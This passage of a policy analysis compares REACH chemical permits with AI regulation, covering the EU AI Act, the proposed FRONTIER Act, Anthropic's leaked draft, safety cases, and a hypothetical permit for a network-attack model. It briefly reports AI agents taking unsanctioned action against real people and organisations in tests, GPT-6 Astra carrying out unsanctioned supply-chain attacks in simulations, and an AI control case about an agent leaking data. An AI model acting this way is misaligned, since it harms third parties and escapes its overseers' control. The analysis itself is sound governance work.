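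- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- locating or identifying someone suspected of one of the serious crimes listed in the Act

The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to permit them. Even there, a court or an independent authority must authorise each use. Police must give reasons for their request, and the court or authority may approve it only if it is satisfied by the evidence that the use is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, area and the people it targets.

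Police use of live facial recognition in public places is illegal by default, and whoever wants to use it has to produce the evidence, as on REACH's socio-economic route. Benefits count, because police must consider the harm that could follow from not using the system as well as its effects on people's rights. Article 5 of the AI Act contains no separate test of alternatives, but in EU law a measure is not normally necessary if a less intrusive one would work as well. If detectives could find a missing child by tracing a phone, they would struggle to justify scanning every face in a railway station.

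In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they have to stop at once and delete the data. DCC, by contrast, sold lead chromates for almost seven years after the sunset date.

Article 5 controls the use of the technology, so a company does not need a court's permission to develop it. The software falls into the Act's high-risk category, as do systems that screen job applicants. Providers will have to show that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, but most can carry out the assessment themselves. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month.

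### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has the burden of proof. The outcome determines only which duties apply, and the provider can release the model either way.

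A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but does not need a permit. The Commission can evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The model stays on the market until the Commission acts, which makes these rules more like a REACH restriction than an authorisation.

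The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to prior justification. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to define in advance which systemic risks they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining that judgment and what conditions would invalidate it, normally by the time they release the model.

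Under the Code, the company sets the standard and decides whether it has met that standard. The AI Office can disagree, but only after the company has decided. If REACH worked this way, DCC would have written its own definition of a suitable alternative, concluded that none existed, and sent ECHA its reasons as it began selling.

The Code also does not require a company to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks or that a safer model could not do the same job. For example, a company that releases a model with strong hacking skills has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not have to explain why the model needs those skills.

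### The main bill before the US Congress

Sponsors from both parties took the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's record of the bill. AI legislation has largely stalled in Washington, but that may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs.

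The bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

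Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. REACH's socio-economic test has a similar condition, but it also requires that no suitable alternative exists, which the bill does not. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes easily, even if a competitor already sells one that does the same work with a hundredth of the risk.

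No developer would have to meet even this standard before releasing a model. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent evaluator, which would report at least every six months. The evaluator would also examine models used only inside the company. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

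The bill would require evaluators, not models, to be licensed. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and present adequate methods. It could lose the licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it shows that it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The bill would fine developers for refusing to hire an evaluator, give it access or answer its questions. It would not require a good assessment before release, although the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

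One provision bars a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it files a statement and pays a fee. This resembles a permit requirement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it, so if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

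Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". On that wording, the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could come later.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. Suppose the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide. The decision would come on day 40, and the provisional order would lapse on day 45 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one first. A final order lasts 90 days, so extending the suspension past day 135 would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

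The government has the burden of proof at the hearing. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also decides whether the government has met that burden. A court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it. The prohibition in the U.S. House of Representatives bill expires unless the government justifies it again, whereas a REACH permit normally expires unless the company again justifies its use of the chemical.

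The bill would also prevent states from creating their own permit systems. It would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including any requirement to get approval before developing or releasing a model if that requirement is meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

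These thresholds are similar to those in the House bill, but the procedure is very different. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

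The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition. But the draft gives the developer another argument even after the government has proved that a disaster could be imminent.

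Involving a judge could help stop an administration from using emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. But a judge's involvement causes delay, and if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can copy them before the court rules. The House bill deals with this by letting the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

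Like the House bill, the draft would override several state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the House bill on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticised it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

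In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported something closer to a permit system. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk, and compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) inspection of aircraft before they enter service. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before passengers can fly in it, whereas under the October draft the government would have to show that a model is dangerous.

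### Amodei's plan for slowing development

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and limits on the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance, but considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

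A fixed waiting period applies whether or not anyone can prove that a model is dangerous, so neither side benefits from doubt. It gives evaluators time to find problems, but when it ends, the company can proceed without justifying its decision unless another rule requires it to.

Anthropic has voluntarily introduced a shorter version: it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas, whereas the House bill would stop states from adding new obligations on catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state law and about keeping developers liable for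 harm even if they comply with AI legislation, but considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control, for example by making it harder for new companies to compete. Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays that a start-up could not. But legislators could limit the expensive duties to the largest companies, as the House bill does, and a waiting period for the strongest models would burden the leading companies most.

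### Licences and safety cases

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would go further and put the burden of proof on developers from the start. Their 2024 paper, *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "unlawfulness by default" for high-risk AI. A developer would have to prove in advance that its system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its legal basis and purposes are legitimate.

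This proposal's burden of proof is the closest to that of REACH, but it covers different harms. Its conditions suit software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A model that gives everyone equally accurate instructions for making a virus could meet most of these conditions, so a regulator would have to rely mainly on the legitimate-purpose requirement.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider a system modelled on US drug approval. They find that a simple version would fit advanced AI badly because it is hard to define the product that needs approval, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They expect other forms of AI regulation and better tests to help overcome some of these problems.

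Other researchers have worked on the evidence a developer could present in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already rely on safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that has testers try to get around an AI assistant's safeguards. The developer measures how much effort this takes, then estimates how many would-be attackers the safeguards would discourage and how much risk would remain.

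A safety case for a model that might act against its developer's wishes needs different evidence. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, also from 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues outline one for a company's internal AI agent that might try to leak data. The company has to show that its testers brought out the agent's full ability to leak data, that its security measures will work as well in real use as in the tests, and that it has cautiously estimated the remaining chance of a leak. A weakness in any of these claims undermines the whole argument.

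Requiring a safety case before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, as REACH puts it on the applicant. The developer would only have to show that the risk is low enough, as applicants do on REACH's adequate control route.

None of these proposals uses REACH as its main model. The House bill does not mention it, Amodei's comparison was with aviation, and Carpenter and Ezell's is with medicines.

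### What happens when the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose tests cannot settle whether a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If REACH's burden of proof applied, the developer could not get a permit. Under the AI Act, the developer could release the model if it judged the risk acceptable. The House bill would also allow the release, but the Secretary could suspend the model on adequate evidence of a present and material risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to convince a judge.

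| Regime | What triggers it | Who decides | Who has to prove what | Do benefits or alternatives count? | While the question is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, socio-economic route | Sale or use of an Annex XIV substance after its sunset date | European Commission | The applicant, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists | Both | Use continues if the company applied on time; otherwise it stops |
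| AI Act, real-time biometric identification | Each police use in a public place | Court or independent authority | The police, that the use is necessary and proportionate | Benefits do; alternatives matter to necessity | No use, except in emergencies if police request authorisation within 24 hours |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | The provider; the Commission can intervene later | The provider explains how it manages risk; the Commission has to substantiate its concerns | The law requires proof of neither | The provider can release the model |
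| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | More than 10²⁶ training calculations, with extra duties for larger companies | The developer; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model | The Secretary, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Benefits count in evaluators' assessments; there is no alternatives test | The developer can use and release the model until the Secretary issues an order |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Federal court | The Commerce Department, that the model poses such a risk | The court considers the harm from blocking the model | The developer can release the model until the court issues an order |
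| Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal | High-risk AI | Licensing authority | The developer, that the system is fair, accurate, non-manipulative and legitimate | Neither is a separate condition | The system is unlawful |

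## Applying the permit test to a dangerous AI capability

The AI Act and the American bills do not require a developer to prove that no safer alternative could do what its model does. The hypothetical case below applies that requirement, and the rest of REACH's socio-economic route, to a model that can attack computer networks.

Suppose a country passes a law that requires an agency to list dangerous AI capabilities. Nobody may offer a model with a listed capability without a permit for a stated use. A developer applies to sell a model that can break into hardened networks, which have strong, up-to-date defences. It would sell only to vetted defenders, such as security teams at banks and hospitals, who would use the model to find weaknesses before criminals do. The law, the developer and the sums of money are invented, but the test results and incidents are real.

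Such an application is realistic. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse.

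### Listing the capability

The agency first needs evidence that the capability exists. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours.

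AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the highest level, Elite. These models can therefore defeat some well-protected systems, though perhaps not the best-protected ones.

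The agency could base its list entry on OpenAI's definition of "Critical" capability. A model meets this definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

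Chromium trioxide has a fixed formula that a laboratory can identify, but a model's abilities depend partly on the tools and computing power that testers give it. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes which tasks a model can do. For example, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429, so stopping each run at $400 would have cut off more than half of its successes. A usable list entry would therefore have to specify both the capability and the test, including the budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

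Even a well-designed test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all 12 runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 22%. A model that succeeded 22% of the time would still fail 12 independent runs about 5% of the time.

If the agency had to prove that each new model had the listed capability, as authorities must establish a chemical's hazard, a developer could benefit from testing as little as possible. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" capability in early tests, so it strengthened its safeguards as if the model might have it. A law could similarly require the developer of any very advanced model either to rule out the listed capability or to apply for a permit.

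The agency could list an ability before any model has it, an advantage over ECHA, which lists chemicals that already exist. This matters because capabilities appear quickly and listing can be slow. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a hardened one. Under REACH, one substance took almost three years to move from public consultation to Annex XIV.

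### Training, release or use

| Where the permit applies | What the developer can show | What a refusal would prevent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Forecasts based on smaller models | The model's existence, and so its theft or escape | Nobody has measured the finished model's abilities |
| Release | Tests of the finished model | Misuse by customers | Theft or an accident during testing can happen first |
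| Use | Each customer's purpose and security | Misuse by that customer | There may be thousands of applications, and people with stolen copies will not apply |

REACH's exemption for manufacturing is a poor model for AI, because a developer can cause harm before it sells anything. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. AISI disclosed a similar incident in one of its own tests, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

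A developer could not pass the full REACH test before training, because it would have to name the use, estimate its benefits and compare alternatives for a model whose abilities nobody had yet measured. It would probably be more workable to apply fixed security rules during training and testing, and the full permit test before release. The release permit should also cover the developer's internal use of the model, since that can do damage too. Customers would rely on the developer's permit, as DCC's customers relied on its permit for lead chromates.

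### Defining the use

If the developer applied to use its model for "cybersecurity", the agency would face the problem that the Court of Justice found in the chromium trioxide permit, where the descriptions were too vague for anyone to look for alternatives. The developer should instead apply for two separate uses:

1. searching a program's source code for flaws and drafting repairs
2. attacking a live network, with its owner's written permission, to test the defences

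If the agency had significant doubts about one use, the developer could still get a permit for the other.

An authorised use of a chemical usually involves particular premises and equipment, so an inspector can visit a factory and see that it is plating piston rings. But a customer with access to the model can redirect it from the customer's own network to someone else's by typing a different instruction. Specifying a permitted use would therefore restrict little unless the developer could also enforce it technically, for example by checking who owns a network before the model attacks it.

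The model might also act outside the permitted use without anyone telling it to. Unlike a chromium trioxide leak, this could involve the model selecting a new target. According to AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target the software or services that others depend on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

The number of customers creates a further problem. Suppose 1,000 organisations each give 20 employees access, and criminals take over one account in 1,000 each year. They would then take over 20 of the 20,000 accounts each year. In the chromium case, the Court required exposure data that represented every workplace. By the same reasoning, this developer would need evidence about how all its customers protect their accounts, and good results from a few large banks would not be enough.

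### Safer ways to do the same job

The developer now has to prove that no suitable alternative exists. For the lead chromates, the relevant comparison was between finished products, such as two painted cranes. Here, the comparison is between ways of finding and repairing weaknesses before criminals exploit them. If the developer described the job as "breaking into hardened networks", only another dangerous model could do it.

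A narrower model might find flaws but be much worse at exploiting them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber developed working attacks for 948 Linux flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol for 166. The older model could still be suitable for defence, because a programmer can often repair a flaw without first writing an attack. The Court of Justice rejected a general rule that an alternative must involve no loss of performance, so the developer would have to show what its customers could not do with the weaker model.

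The developer might argue that customers need working attacks to decide which flaws to repair first. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that programmers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in a single month, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The argument would be reasonable if the developer could show that the weaker model ranked the flaws badly. Without that evidence, its application for source-code work should fail. Its case for testing live networks is stronger, because the customer needs to know whether an attacker could get in.

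Another option is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. AISI tested this on protein models with published weights and found it effective and selective, though the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. The method would probably work less well for network security, because a description of a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders. It makes more sense for the developer's general-purpose model, whose ordinary users rarely need to break into computer systems.

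Staged access, in which the developer starts with a few trusted customers and adds more later, is not a true alternative because the same hazard remains in use, as it does when a plating shop adds ventilation. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers for defensive work, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The agency could still consider whether a small first stage would make a larger one unnecessary. If 50 organisations that maintain widely used software could repair most of the serious flaws, the developer would struggle to explain why it needed 1,000 customers.

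Human experts already test networks for a fee. If 10,000 organisations need testing and each test takes an expert 20 days, annual tests would take 200,000 days, or about 1,000 experts working 200 days each. Monthly tests would take 12,000 experts. Whether people are a suitable alternative therefore depends on how often the defenders need to test, and the developer would have to justify that frequency with evidence. A preference for constant testing would not be enough, just as a customer's preference for a particular shade of yellow should not be.

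### Whether a rival's model counts as an alternative

If another company already sold an equally dangerous model to defenders, that model would probably not count as an alternative. ECHA generally treats a substitute as unsuitable if it is at least as hazardous as the original.

By analogy with DCC's case, the developer could lose its permit if a rival offered a model with the same skills and much better protection against theft, even if the developer had no safer model of its own to sell. DCC's customers could have bought bismuth vanadate from BASF, and the Commission took such products into account when it refused DCC authorisation in 2022.

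The developer might also argue that refusing it a permit would achieve little because its rival's model was already available. This argument bears on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose that, without the permit, the rival would serve 80% of the developer's customers. The permit would then add only 20% of the benefit the developer claimed. If it also added only 20% of the risk, the ratio of benefit to risk would be unchanged, and the rival's existence would not help the developer.

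The argument is stronger if attackers can already download the rival's model, because a refusal would then take a tool from defenders without reducing what attackers can do. It weakens as more developers apply. If ten models all serve the same defenders, the tenth adds little benefit, but its weights are one more target for thieves. The agency would have to consider the combined risk from all the permits it had granted, as ECHA did for areas with more than one chromium site.

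### Comparing the benefit with a possible disaster

Suppose the model would bring defenders €1 billion a year in benefits that they could not get from older models or human experts. Benefits of this kind are real. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as highly severe. Suppose also that criminals who stole the model could cause €1 trillion of damage by disabling power and payment systems in many countries.

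The break-even probability is the yearly chance of disaster at which the expected loss equals the benefit:

€1 billion ÷ €1,000 billion = 0.001, or 0.1% a year.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected yearly loss | Ratio of benefit to loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | €0.1 billion | 10:1 |
| 0.1% | €1 billion | 1:1 |
| 1% | €10 billion | 1:10 |

If credible estimates of the risk range from 0.01% to 1%, we cannot tell whether the benefits outweigh it. Under REACH's burden of proof, the agency would have to refuse the permit because the developer had not shown that they do. If the agency instead had to prove that the risk was greater, the developer could sell the model. The outcome would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof, and a better estimate of the benefits would matter little unless it differed from the earlier one by a factor of ten.

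This is very different from the hypothetical plating company, which passed by 45 to 1. RAC could estimate deaths from studies of chromate workers. No comparable record exists for AI disasters, and collecting one would take too long. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster was below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 years of use without one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Running 100 similar models at once would reduce the wait to about 30 years.

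The developer would therefore have to build its estimate from separate steps. Suppose it argues that thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights, that 10% of such thieves would attempt a very large attack, and that 10% of those attempts would succeed:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01% a year.

That is a tenth of the break-even figure. But if each of the three numbers could be three times too low, the true figure could be 27 times higher, or 0.27%, and the permit would fail.

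The developer could respond by improving its security. If outside tests supported a theft risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the worst case would fall to 0.027%, well below the break-even point. A practical advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it gives the company a reason to pay for safeguards whose effect others can check. The approach works less well for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because even the steps in the calculation are disputed.

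The benefit also depends on the alternatives. If defenders could get 90% of it from a narrower model, the dangerous one would add only €100 million a year, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.01%.

### Conditions and the review period

Suppose the developer narrows its application to testing live networks and passes the permit test. The agency then has to write conditions that an inspector could check. A condition such as "for responsible defenders only" would have the same fault as the lead chromate permit, because customers would judge for themselves whether they qualified. The agency could instead limit the number of customers, require them to log in with physical security keys, and have the developer record the network owner's permission before each test. It could also require the developer to keep the model's weights on its own computers.

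Keeping the weights there would be the most important condition. When the Commission withdraws a chemical permit, sales stop and users eventually run out of the substance. A model can be copied at almost no cost and used indefinitely, so if the developer published the weights, withdrawing the permit later would not remove the model from circulation. Approval for publication would in effect be permanent, and the agency should demand stronger evidence before granting it.

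The review period would have to be much shorter than REACH's. SEAC recommended 12 years for most uses of the lead chromates, but AISI found in 2026 that leading models with published weights were only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Six months would be a reasonable starting point. The developer should also have to return to the agency whenever it gives the model new tools or more computing power, or discovers an ability that earlier tests missed.

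As with the lead chromates, a short review period would not make up for missing evidence about alternatives. The agency would also have to drop REACH's rule that sales may continue while an application is pending, because a disaster could happen within a few months.

### What a delay of 34 months would mean

DCC waited nearly 34 months for its first permit. AI would change a great deal in that time. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that rate held for DCC's 33.6 months, the growth would be:

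2^(33.6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2^9.33 ≈ 640, or about 640-fold.

The longest tasks that public models can do would grow from 27 hours to about 17,000, more than eight years of full-time work.

The calculation extends a trend far beyond the data, and the multiple does not mean that models would be 640 times more dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models went from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler (2026) tried in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. But even a 10% change in either direction would move the result to about 360-fold or 1,300-fold.

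Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too high at an 80% success rate. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would make real progress slower than the calculation assumes, whereas a constant gap would not affect the growth rate.

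AISI's figures for cyber tasks are more relevant. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That would give about 140-fold growth over the same period, and newer models have since exceeded the projection. On any of these estimates, the agency would be using an outdated analysis of alternatives to decide on a model that rival models had long overtaken.

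The model would not become more capable while its application was pending. Defenders would bear the cost of delay, losing €2.8 billion over 33.6 months at €1 billion a year. Meeting REACH's deadlines would not solve the problem either, because METR's measure would grow about sevenfold during the ten months that RAC and SEAC have for their draft opinions.

A faster procedure seems possible. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its results on 1 December. It could work this quickly because it had already spent five months building the network. An agency could likewise prepare its tests before developers applied. Judging alternatives and benefits would take longer than running a test, but probably months rather than years if the agency had enough staff and the application was narrow.

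### The arguments on each side

Malgieri and Pasquale propose putting the burden of proof on developers. The main practical argument for this is that developers hold most of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR, Anthropic shared confidential information with it but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a legitimate reason to keep information from the public, but an agency with a duty of confidentiality could still require the company to provide it.

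Access would not remove all the doubt. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. When nobody knows the answer, making the developer responsible for proof does not resolve the uncertainty, but it does determine who bears the consequences. There is a good case that the developer should bear them, because it can run more tests, narrow its application or wait, and people whose hospital might lose power cannot.

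David Sacks objected to Amodei's plan on the grounds that regulation favours large companies. That objection is weaker here, because few small companies can train a model with the listed capability. The greater danger may be to small customers. A developer that is responsible for every account will prefer large banks to village clinics, so the agency might have to let security contractors use the model on behalf of smaller organisations.

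The loss of defensive uses is a more serious objection. Horne says AI is enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon's argument could support either side. If defenders are slow to use new tools, the developer has probably overestimated the benefits. But if attackers will get the same abilities anyway, withholding them from defenders worsens the imbalance.

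Current attacks suggest that defenders could manage for a while without the most dangerous models. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses the attacks exploited were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blames attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Against such attacks, a hospital needs to install its updates more urgently than it needs a model that can defeat a hardened network. That may change once attackers have stronger models.

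Rivals abroad would limit what any permit could achieve, because they could publish weights that anyone in the country could download. If models with published weights stay four to seven months behind the leading models, a national permit system would delay access to a dangerous capability by about that long. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair the flaws that the leading models had found. AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

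A developer can also complain that it has to prove a negative. The Court of Justice's answer in the lead chromates case was that negligible uncertainty is acceptable. This works reasonably well for alternatives, because the developer can list the plausible ones, test them and report why they failed. It is less convincing for hidden abilities, which nobody can list in advance. No advanced model could pass if the law required proof that it had none, but the law could require the developer to look for them with a stated budget and independent testers, and to report any it finds later.

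### A general prohibition with narrow exceptions

The law could avoid individual applications by prohibiting everyone from offering or publishing a model that can break into hardened networks, with exceptions for certain users. Any developer that met fixed security requirements could supply such a model to accredited testers working with the network owner's permission and to maintainers of widely used software. This resembles a REACH restriction and, like the essential-use concept, would settle in advance which purposes justify the danger.

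Under the exceptions, the hypothetical developer could start selling to accredited testers as soon as an inspector confirmed that it met the requirements. It would not have to estimate the benefits or prove that human experts were too scarce, because legislators would have weighed the benefits against the possible disaster once, when they wrote the exceptions.

They would have to do so with the same poor estimates. If they made the exception too generous, every developer could use it, and the total risk would grow with each one that did. If they made it too narrow, it would exclude useful work that nobody had foreseen, perhaps until parliament passed another act. A prohibition would not solve the problem of measurement either, because someone would still have to decide whether a model had the forbidden ability, and how much testing was enough to show that it did not.

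The number of developers probably matters most in choosing between the two designs. When only one or two companies have a capability, an agency can examine each model closely, and general rules would rest on very little experience. Once ten have it, separate permits would produce queues like those that led the Commission to propose a restriction for chromium. If open models continue to follow within months, that many developers could have the capability before the agency finished its first review.

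Like the proposed chromium restriction, a prohibition with exceptions would also weaken the pressure to find something safer. A narrower model might be good enough within a year, yet a developer that met the security requirements could keep selling the dangerous one indefinitely. Legislators could restore some of the pressure by making each exception expire after a year unless defenders showed they still needed the dangerous model.
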